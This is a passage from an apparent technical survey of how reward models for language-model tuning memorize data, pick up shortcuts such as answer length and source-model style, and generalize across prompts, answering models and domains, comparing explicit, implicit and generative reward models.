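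The pattern has a simpler possible explanation in each dataset, though. On PRISM, the training loss included a term based on the gap between the user's scores. Earlier work cited in the paper found that this kind of term helps with clearly separated pairs and hurts with similar ones, so the loss may have produced part of the pattern.

COMMUNITY has no scores, so strength of preference was estimated from cases where several users saw the same prompt and answers. A weak preference there means that users disagreed. If 60% of them chose answer A over answer B, a model that sees only the text can't average more than 0.60 on those labels, however much it memorizes. Even an ideal reward model would therefore fit strong preferences in the training data better than weak ones.

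### The answering model as a shortcut

A reward model's input doesn't identify the language model that wrote an answer, but the reward model can still pick up on that model's style. On PRISM, the reward models' average scores for the 21 answering models closely followed users' average ratings. When users chose an answer from a generally less popular model, the reward models did moderately worse on training pairs and much worse on held-out pairs. They had apparently learned which models' answers users usually prefer and memorized the exceptions in the training data.

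Within PRISM, this guess is sensible because some models do write better answers. It becomes a shortcut when the answers come from new models or when a weak model writes the better answer.

Stronger reward models show related effects. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top model on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. They calculated how likely each of ten language models was to write a given answer, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with particular language models. These larger correlations correspond to 4–16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked the answers. Some of this may reflect real quality, if one model's typical answers are better than another's.

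*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Scores mostly rose with a model's Arena rating, but some models, such as a preference-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, scored far higher than their ratings justified. The team added a constant to that model's scores so that its win rate matched its rating, then relabelled 20,000 pairs using the corrected scores and trained on them. For one reward model, accuracy on the chat part of the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the uncorrected labels gave 68.9%, so the gain came from the correction rather than the extra data.

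The overrated models had all gone through preference optimization, so their high scores may come from over-optimization rather than from reward models recognizing models whose text appeared in their training data.

### Annotator groups

On COMMUNITY, the reward models did worst on pairs from people with at most a secondary education, who supplied 22% of the pairs. These pairs also had high CM. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics between this group and other users. The main difference was that nearly all of the group joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. The team concludes that the models memorized an artifact of how the dataset was built.

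That conclusion goes beyond the data. The second wave consisted almost entirely of this group, so the effects of recruitment and education can't be separated. The models also did worse on the group's pairs when the training data included them, though the gap was smaller. Noisier labels, or preferences that differ from the majority's, would produce the same pattern even if the models had not identified the group.

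Annotators can also influence a reward model without it memorizing individual pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a Bradley–Terry model absorbs a consistent shift in labels. Suppose annotators are evenly split between two answers, except that 15% of the labels come from people who are 20 percentage points more likely to choose the cautious one. The overall probability of choosing it rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and a model that fits this exactly raises the cautious answer's relative score by $\log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12$. More labels from the same mix of people would not remove the shift.

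### Length and compliance on unseen pairs

Length and compliance had about twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on training pairs. On PRISM, the models tended to rank a held-out pair correctly if the chosen answer was longer or more complex, and had to memorize pairs where it wasn't. In a separate analysis that didn't use the 84 features, the most memorized PRISM pairs often had very short chosen answers, some of a single word. The models also generalized well to pairs where the chosen answer complied with the request, but had to memorize pairs where users preferred a refusal.

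The pattern for length is less clear on COMMUNITY. Having more words in the chosen answer was associated with better ranking of held-out pairs, but having more sentences or longer sentences was associated with worse ranking.

A length shortcut can favor long or short answers, depending on the training data. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one that was either concise (about 170 words) or padded to about 480. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded.

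### Does memorization do the harm?

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that these patterns will make reward models fail outside their training data. They didn't test this, either by scoring pairs from a third dataset or by using the reward models to tune a language model.

Within each dataset, memorization did limited harm. The models ranked most held-out pairs correctly, few pairs had high CM, and the two extra passes that encouraged memorization lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. Memorization can also help. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* argues that when a dataset has many rare and unusual cases, it may contain too few examples of each to learn a rule, so a model may have to memorize some of them to do well on similar new cases. A preferred refusal in a dataset full of compliant answers could be such a case. Results for language models are mixed. *Rote Learning Considered Useful*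 (2025) cites work that links memorization to worse generalization in logic, mathematics and programming, but also a finding that memorizing wrong labels did not harm factual reasoning.

CM is also the wrong measure for overfitting to a dataset. Like an ordinary held-out test, it misses a shortcut that works on nearly every pair. For example, the multimodal reward model trained on POVID would probably show very little CM, although it failed on RLHF-V. Pairs with high CM are mostly the exceptions to a shortcut. Testing which features predict the ranking of held-out pairs gives better evidence of the shortcut itself.

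### Changing the training data

Two other teams changed the training data to see whether a bias changed with it. Both used Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 preference pairs used to train many open reward models.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to add one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a Skywork-trained reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's. They link this to imbalances in the training data. For example, when only one answer in a pair used a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time.

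But the size of the imbalance doesn't predict how often reward models disagree with people. Lists had a large imbalance, yet the models disagreed with people least often about them. Jargon had only a slight imbalance, at 54.4%, and the models disagreed with people about it more than half the time.

The team then trained the models on extra pairs whose rejected answers had an added bias. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though it rose for lists and flattery. GPT-4o rewrote the answers for both training and testing, so part of the gain may be specific to its way of adding jargon or padding.

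In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving each Skywork preference pair more weight would change a reward model's loss on different parts of RM-Bench. They used the estimates to reweight the pairs, then retrained the model without adding data. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the benchmark's "hard" part, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the "easy" part, where style favours the right answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the model relied less on style without becoming better at judging content. Because the reweighting targeted RM-Bench, testing on that benchmark favours the method. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

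The largest side effect was a drop in accuracy, from 96% to 52%, on the easy version of harmless questions that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. The team traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed it with a further training run. The longer answer was better in those pairs, so weakening the preference for length also weakened the preference for the better answer.

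The weights calculated for this 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and partly in a Llama model. This suggests that much of the bias comes from the pairs rather than from how one model learns them.

### Biases from the base model

Some biases in reward models come from the underlying language model rather than the preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. They scored every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The original language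 models differed in the same way before any reward training.

The gap between reward models from two base model families narrowed early in training on Skywork but did not close. With another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Even then, a gap remained between reward models based on Qwen, a third family, and those from both of the other families. Comparisons of reward models trained on different data therefore need to use the same base model throughout.

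## Separating new prompts from new answering models

Moving a reward model to another dataset usually changes the prompts, the answering models and the labellers together, so a drop in accuracy has several possible causes. Hong and colleagues (ICML 2025) changed the prompts and the answering models separately and used a single model for all the labelling. Their text reward models lost almost no accuracy on unseen prompts, but about 5 points on answers from unseen models. They attribute this drop to a side effect of the Bradley–Terry loss, and the penalty they propose recovers a small part of the lost accuracy.

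### Four test sets from one dataset

The data came from UltraFeedback, in which each prompt has four answers from a pool of 17 language models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia-12B. After removing duplicates, Hong and colleagues had 62,282 prompts and picked 51,200 for training. For each of these, they drew two of the four answers at random and used ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, to label the better one. They treated these labels as the true preference, much as Gao and colleagues did with their "gold" model.

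They then tested each reward model on four sets, all labelled by ArmoRM:

- **Same prompts, same answering models:** the two unused answers to each training prompt.
- **New prompts:** all four original answers to the prompts left out of training. The paper gives their number as 12,800, though subtraction leaves only 11,082.
- **New answering models:** four new answers to each training prompt, written by Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Mistral-7B. Many of the 17 original models are based on Llama 2, so the team chose other families.
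- **Both new:** answers from the four new models to the left-out prompts.

The first set has one pair of answers per prompt and uses accuracy as its measure. The other three have four answers per prompt and use Kendall's τ, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so a model that orders five correctly has a τ of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If no scores are tied, accuracy equals (τ + 1)/2, and the table below uses this conversion to put all four sets on one scale.

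| Base of the reward model | Same prompts, same models | New prompts | New answering models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

New prompts alone changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.3 points, while new answering models alone lowered it by 3.8 to 6.1 points. Changing the prompts as well as the answering models lowered accuracy by at most another half a point.

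The split also matters for choosing between reward models. The larger Qwen model beats the larger Llama model by 1.3 points on new prompts but loses by 1.4 on new answering models. A developer who held out only prompts, as is usual, would pick the Qwen model, even though it would be the worse choice for scoring answers from unfamiliar answering models.

### Is it really the answers?

The translation experiment by LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found the same ordering with human labels. Translating the prompts cost their reward model only about two points, but translating the answers cost 6.6 points and translating both cost 7.9. (The survey by Liu and colleagues attributes the 6.6-point drop to random word changes, but it comes from the translations.)

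Translated answers also made the model overconfident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 14.5 to 20.0 points with translated answers, but fell to 10.8 with translated prompts.

Still, the comparison in Hong and colleagues' data is uneven. Their new prompts are a random sample from the same collection as the training prompts, which makes this set an in-distribution test, while the new answers come from different model families. A fairer comparison would measure the effect of new answering models against the effect of a new kind of prompt, such as legal questions for a reward model trained on general chat. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) defines prompt shift in this stricter way, as a change in the distribution that prompts come from.

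The new answers may also be harder to rank. The training pool mixes very strong and very weak models, so many of its pairs should be easy to rank. The four new models are all small and instruction-tuned, and their answers are probably closer in quality, which could explain some of the 5-point drop. Training a second reward model on the new models' answers and testing both reward models on both sets of answers would show whether this is the case, but the design has only one training set.

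A less flattering explanation for the small effect of new prompts is that reward models may not use the prompt much. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the words of the prompts with random ones, accuracy fell less than they expected, and they concluded that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. A model that scores answers mostly by their wording would pass a test on new prompts. Similarly, the multimodal reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details* kept most of their accuracy without the image.

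### Why the loss spreads out the hidden states

Hong and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry loss itself makes reward models fragile. A reward is the product $w^\top h(x,y)$ of the final layer's weights and the network's last internal vector, or hidden state. Any such product equals the lengths (norms) of the two vectors times the cosine of the angle $\psi$ between them:

$$r(x,y) = \|w\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi.$$

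The difference between two rewards has the same form:

$$\Delta r = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \|w\|\,\|h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\|\cos\psi_\Delta,$$

where $\psi_\Delta$ is the angle between $w$ and the difference of the two hidden states. Since the loss keeps falling as $\Delta r$ grows, training pushes on all three factors.

Two of them have little room to grow. The cosine can't exceed 1. The length of $w$ starts near 1 because of how developers usually initialize the layer, and it barely moves. The size of its update for one pair is

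$$\sigma(-\Delta r)\,\|h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\|.$$

Early in training, the second factor is small because a language model's hidden states start out close together. Later, the first factor is small because the model orders most pairs correctly. The team trained each model with four random seeds and found that $\|w\|$ did stay near 1.

The remaining factor is the distance between the hidden states. Suppose $\|w\|$ is 1, the distance is 2 and the cosine is 0.5. The reward gap is then 1, and the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.73. If the difference between the hidden states pointed exactly along $w$, the gap would be 2 and the probability 0.88. To reach a gap of 3 and a probability of 0.95, the hidden states would have to move further apart. In the team's three-billion-parameter models, the average distance and its variance grew throughout training, and the tail of very large values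 lengthened.

A reward is proportional to the length of the hidden state, so an unfamiliar answer that happens to produce a long hidden state gets an extreme score. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning select for extreme scores. In the standard models, the range of lengths differed between the four test sets.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *When Distance Distracts* that the same distance also distorts what a reward model learns. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, the pair whose hidden states are five times as far apart produces an update roughly five times as large. Answers that differ greatly in style tend to be far apart, while a correct program and a copy with one logical error are close together, so the model learns least about subtle errors. Their fix, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by the pair's own distance. With an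 average of 5, pairs at distances 10 and 2 get weights of 0.5 and 2.5, which evens out their updates. NormBT raised scores by more than 5% on the reasoning part of the RewardBench benchmark.

Hong and colleagues call the spread in hidden-state lengths the main source of over-optimization, but their comparisons between losses can't prove this. A loss that rewards large margins more strongly did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on all four sets, as their account predicts. A loss that stops rewarding a pair once its margin is large enough helped the Llama models slightly on new answers but hurt the Qwen models. A loss that divides the reward gap by the size of the two rewards, which removes the incentive to inflate them, did worst. They take this to mean that the length of the hidden state carries useful information. They may be right, but the result also means that reducing inflation isn't always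 better.

### The batch sum-to-zero penalty

Their own remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR). Training processes pairs in batches, and BSR adds a penalty on the average reward in each batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT-BSR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\bar r^{\,2}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,w}) + r(x_i,y_{i,l})\big].$$

$B$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the penalty, was 0.001 in the main experiments.

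Suppose a batch has two pairs, one with scores of 3 (chosen) and 1 (rejected) and the other with 6 and 2. The average score is 3, so the penalty is 9 before multiplying by $\lambda$. If the model lowers every score by 3, the pairs become 0 and −2, and 3 and −1, so the average and the penalty both fall to 0. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change, because the gaps are still 2 and 4.

This example raises a problem for the paper's explanation that BSR penalizes individual outliers. Scores of 50 and −50 also average zero, so they incur no penalty. The paper's formula makes the gradient for each answer proportional to that answer's own reward, but differentiating the penalty gives $\bar r/B$, which is the same for every answer in the batch. The published formula would be correct for a penalty on the average of the squared rewards.

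BSR still narrowed the range of hidden-state lengths and made it more consistent across the four sets, possibly because the reward has no constant term. Without one, a model can only give every answer a large positive or negative score by making the hidden states long. During reinforcement learning, scores from a standard eight-billion-parameter reward model ran from about −11 to −5, while those from a BSR model stayed between about −1 and 1. If $\|w\|$ is 1, a score of −8 needs a hidden state at least 8 units long. BSR also weakly and indirectly limits the spread, because rewards that vary a lot between prompts will rarely average exactly zero in a random batch.

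BSR improved accuracy only slightly when both the prompts and the answering models were new. It added 0.7 points for the smaller Llama model, nothing measurable for the smaller Qwen model, and 1.1 and 1.2 points for the two larger models. The average gain was about 0.75 points, but the standard models had lost 5.6 points on this set, so most of the loss from unfamiliar answers remained.

The team also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the Skywork preference data and tested it on RM-Bench. The baseline was the reward model that Skywork's developers had released.

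| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (released model) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

As with the reweighting in *Patterning in Practice*, reliance on style fell but judgement of content did not improve. The reduced reliance on style could still be useful, because *RM-Bench* reported that accuracy on the hard pairs was the best predictor of how well a tuned model performed, while accuracy on the easy pairs predicted almost nothing.

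### What happened in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning keeps changing the answering model, so a reward model's weakness on unfamiliar answers should matter more there than its weakness on unfamiliar prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) makes the same division theoretically, splitting the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the answers it later scores into one part due to the prompts and one due to the tuned model. Only the second part changes during tuning.

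In their first experiment, Hong and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with two of the larger Qwen reward models, one standard and one with BSR, and used ArmoRM to check progress. Each reward model's own score kept rising. ArmoRM's score stalled in the second half of training with the standard model but continued to improve with BSR.

The second experiment used the eight-billion-parameter reward models, with $\lambda$ set to 0.001. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 as a judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

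| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Tuned with the standard reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Tuned with the BSR reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The paper's abstract describes this as a 40% cut in length with a 7% increase in win rate. The 40% is relative to the model before reinforcement learning (the cut is 39% relative to the standard reward model). The 7% is the relative increase from 8.41% to 9.02%, or 0.6 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so if each prompt were scored as a win or loss, each win rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point. The improvement in quality could therefore easily be due to chance.

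The difference in length is far too large for that, but its meaning is less clear. BSR made answers much shorter than they were at the start. The standard reward model didn't make them longer, so BSR did more than prevent padding. The BSR reward model was also worse than the standard one on RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the better answer is often the more elaborate one, so it may have learned some preference for shorter answers.

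Other work supports a link between robustness and better tuning. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. Outputs from models aligned with these reward models won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs from models aligned with a standard reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the tuned model's hidden states into the reward model, so that the scoring can adapt as the answers drift. The paper proves that this lowers an upper bound on the reward model's misalignment, under a condition on how well the two models' information combines. Reducing the upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error in practice.

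A new answering model doesn't always make a reward unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* calibrated its reward on answers from four models, then froze it and used it to score a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B, during reinforcement learning. Over 25,600 answers checked against a key, the reward's probabilities matched the true accuracy about twice as closely as the comparison judge's did. But only part of that advantage carried over to the tuned model.

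### A model in place of people, and one criterion throughout

Using ArmoRM as the true preference allows hundreds of thousands of answers to be labelled by the same rule, so inconsistent labelling can't explain the drop on new answering models. But accuracy on the four sets then measures how well a small reward model imitates a larger one. If ArmoRM overrates long answers, a small model that also overrates them is scored as correct. ArmoRM may also be less reliable on answers from models unlike those in its training data, and the experiment depends most on its labels for those answers.

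The choice of ArmoRM may also affect the comparison between model families. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from their base model. Llama-based reward models might therefore agree with ArmoRM more often than Qwen-based ones, for reasons unrelated to robustness.

The other limit is that all four sets use ArmoRM's preferences as the criterion. Suppose a reward model agrees with ArmoRM on 80% of pairs in every set, and a developer then deploys it for users who agree with ArmoRM on only 70%. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the reward model matches these users on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of pairs. The four results would still be 80%, just as they would if the users agreed with ArmoRM on every pair.

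RM-Bench and AlpacaEval apply other criteria, but they also change both the prompts and the answers, so they mix the effects that the four sets were meant to separate. To isolate a change in preference, the team would have needed a fifth set with the same prompts and answers, relabelled by people or by a reward model with different priorities.

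## Explicit, implicit and generative reward models under domain shift

Developers can also change how a reward model computes its reward without changing its training data. The reward can be explicit (a score from an added layer), implicit (the $\beta\log\rho(y)$ of a DPO-tuned model) or generative (a verdict in words).

Explicit, implicit and generative reward models can all start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs, but they transfer differently. In the main comparison, explicit rewards were more accurate than implicit ones on reworded answers, while implicit rewards were often more accurate on new subjects such as code.

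### Early evidence against implicit rewards

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared explicit and implicit rewards using three base models. Both types were trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

Across the nine combinations of base model and training set, average in-distribution accuracy was 76.7% for implicit rewards and 76.6% for explicit ones. On out-of-distribution datasets, the averages were 63.5% and 66.3%. The paper reports that using the implicit reward reduced accuracy by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Explicit rewards were more accurate in 52% of the in-distribution comparisons but in more than 90% of the out-of-distribution ones, so an ordinary held-out test would not have shown the difference.

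Still, the type of reward explains only a small part of the fall in accuracy. Explicit rewards also scored 10 points lower on the other datasets, compared with 13 for implicit ones.

The gap varied with the datasets. When Gemma 2B was trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human-labelled conversations, the implicit reward was about 5 points behind on two other chat datasets. When it was trained on Chatbot Arena conversations, the implicit reward was about 1 point ahead on two of the five datasets.

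### Changed wording and changed domain

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* separates two kinds of shift that the earlier work mostly mixed together. The team trained six language models with one to eight billion parameters as both explicit and implicit reward models, once on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and once on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

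To change only the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase both answers in each UltraFeedback test pair, reusing as few words as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. They read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 faithful. To change the domain, they used test sets from other subjects. The table gives average accuracy over the six base models and three random seeds.

| Test set | Trained on chat: explicit | Trained on chat: implicit | Trained on mathematics: explicit | Trained on mathematics: implicit |
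|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

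**In-distribution.** The explicit reward was almost 11 points ahead on chat, and the two types tied at 97% on mathematics.

After training on chat, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward on all three reworded test sets. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording, because the implicit reward was already behind on the original answers. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of each type by between 6 and 7 points, while translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit reward and only 3 for the implicit one. The implicit reward kept 54% of its original margin above chance after paraphrasing, compared with 74% for the explicit reward, but it kept 77–79% after translation, compared with 58–64%.

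The models trained on mathematics give stronger evidence of fragility. Both types scored 97% on RewardMATH, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit reward model scored 99% and the implicit one scored at chance level. The team classes this shift between benchmarks as a change in wording, although the RewardBench pairs are not paraphrases of the RewardMATH ones.

When the domain changed, the ranking often reversed. After training on chat, the implicit reward led by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and by 8 on code, and the two types tied on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, the implicit reward led by 14 points on code, but both types scored below 50% on chat, so their order there means little.

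Each test set has 200 pairs, which gives a single accuracy a standard error of about 3 points. All the models were tested on the same pairs, so averaging over models doesn't remove this uncertainty. The largest gaps are too big to be chance, but the 3-point gap in French could be.

The implicit reward does not always lead on new subjects either. In the 2024 comparison, the team also tested Gemma 2B on RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward led by 83% to 72%, the opposite of the later result. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward led by 74% to 62%. The two papers used different base models, training settings and amounts of data, and neither tested which of these matters.

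### Why implicit rewards depend on particular words

Suppose that every answer is one word. Before tuning, a model gives "yes" a probability of 40% and "no", "certainly" and "nope" 20% each. Tuning on pairs in which "yes" beats "no" raises "yes" to 70% and lowers "no" to 5%. Because training never directly adjusts the other two words, they share the remaining 25% equally. Both fall from 20% to 12.5%, so they have the same implicit reward, even though "certainly" is the better answer.

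An explicit reward model can do better because language models tend to give words with similar meanings similar hidden states. A linear layer that separates "yes" from "no" will therefore often separate "certainly" from "nope" too.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves a general version of this under three main assumptions:

- Training changes only the last layer, so the hidden states stay fixed.
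- Every answer in the training data is a single token (a word or part of one).
- Both types of reward model are able to fit the training pairs perfectly.

The implicit reward then has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of single-token answers that never appeared in training, however good the hidden states are. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every such pair that the widest-margin linear separator of the training data ranks correctly. Depending on the hidden states, that could be anywhere from none to all of them.

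Real answers are longer and share many words with the training data, so the theorem doesn't predict complete failure in practice. But an implicit reward can also do worse than chance, as an analysis of a single training step shows. For an explicit reward with fixed hidden states, a step on one training pair changes the reward of an unseen answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle.$$

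The reward rises if the new answer's hidden state is more closely aligned with that of the chosen answer than with that of the rejected one. For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token $a$ in the new answer with a token $b$ in a training answer. Each term is the similarity between the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by

$$c(a,b) = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi_b(a) - \pi_a(b) + \sum_v \pi_a(v)\,\pi_b(v),$$

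where $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the model's next-token probabilities at those two points. The sum adds the terms for the chosen answer and subtracts those for the rejected one.

Suppose that at both points the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and one other word 0.2. If "yes" is in the chosen answer, its coefficient is 0.38 with itself but −0.42 with "certainly". Rewarding "yes" therefore lowers the reward of "certainly", because the two words are alternatives for the same place in the sentence. Similarly, penalizing "no" can raise the reward of "nope".

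The team produced this reversal with 80 training prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers were phrases such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones were phrases such as "My judgement: no". Both types of reward model ranked these phrases perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit one ranked only about 2% correctly. This is an extreme case, because one word determines the meaning of each answer and training made 50 passes over the data.

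The team also tested other explanations for the gap. One is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained both types to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model reached 99.3% accuracy and the explicit one 98.0%, even though the implicit model never wrote a correct route. In two separate tests, the gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward and when they averaged the explicit reward over all the answer's hidden states.

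Dependence on particular words might also explain why the two papers disagree about in-distribution accuracy. The implicit reward was almost 11 points behind with 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, but at most 3 points behind in the 2024 comparison, which used far more of the dataset. More training pairs cover more wordings, which should help an implicit reward most. Neither team tested this explanation by varying the amount of data.

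### Reward models that answer in words

The simplest generative reward model is asked whether a single answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tested this type and found that it behaved much like an explicit reward model. After training on chat, it scored 71% in-distribution, 66–67% on reworded answers and 50% on RewardBench mathematics. After training on mathematics, it scored 53–55% on chat, which is slightly better than the explicit and implicit models but still close to guessing.

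Other generative models read both answers together. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to output "A" or "B" for the better answer, and compared it with an ordinary explicit reward model trained on the same preference data. Their full method, GRAM, adds an earlier training stage that teaches the model to write two answers to each prompt, without preference labels. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset, Unified-Feedback, and on two outside benchmarks.

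| Base model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Explicit | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Explicit | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Generative | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | GRAM | 70.6% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

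The plain generative model was 2.5 to 3 points worse than the explicit one in-distribution but 6 points better on RewardBench.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the explicit model overfits more easily because its training task is simpler. But their generative model differs from the explicit one in two ways, since it outputs a word and receives both answers side by side. The yes/no model also outputs a word but receives one answer at a time, and it transferred little better than an explicit reward. The improvement may therefore come from receiving both answers together, though the two experiments used different data and very different amounts of it.

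GRAM also uses label smoothing, which treats each preference label as slightly uncertain. If $d$ is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the other, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(d) + \epsilon d.$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the total loss is lowest when $d$ is 2.2 and the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9, so training no longer rewards increasing $d$ indefinitely. Adding smoothing alone to the generative model raised RewardBench accuracy by only 0.7 points for the larger model and 0.2 for the smaller one. Most of GRAM's gain must come from the earlier training stage or from combining that stage with smoothing.

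The first stage works best when it includes the target domain. With 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, a reward model without that stage reached 56.5% accuracy on summaries. Accuracy was 67.4% when the first stage left out summarization and 74.7% when it used only summaries.

GRAM was also more robust in best-of-n selection. A second reward model, trained on other preference data, scored the selected answers. The scores for answers selected by the baseline models began to fall beyond a KL divergence of 3, or about 54 samples per prompt. GRAM largely avoided this decline up to the limit of 244 samples.

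### Written critiques outside their training domains

Some generative reward models write a critique before their verdict. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains such models to judge mathematics, code and safety. The usual method is reinforcement learning on a mixture of the three domains, with a reward for the correct verdict. RM-OPD instead trains a specialist for each domain, then trains one model on critiques it writes itself, using the matching specialist's probabilities to correct it token by token.

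Critiques don't remove the problem of domain shift. After training on mathematics alone, a 7-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 87% to 96% on mathematics and from 87% to 92% on code, but fell from 72% to 69% on safety.

Over 16 test sets from the three training domains, RM-OPD averaged 76.1% and mixed training 72.7%. Results outside those domains were less consistent:

| Test outside the training domains | Untrained | Mixed training | RM-OPD |
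|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 59.43% | 58.14% | 60.98% |
| RMB best-of-n, creative writing | – | 47.02% | 52.32% |
| RMB best-of-n, professional content | – | 45.95% | 52.70% |
| RMB pairs, creative writing | – | 67.72% | 64.96% |

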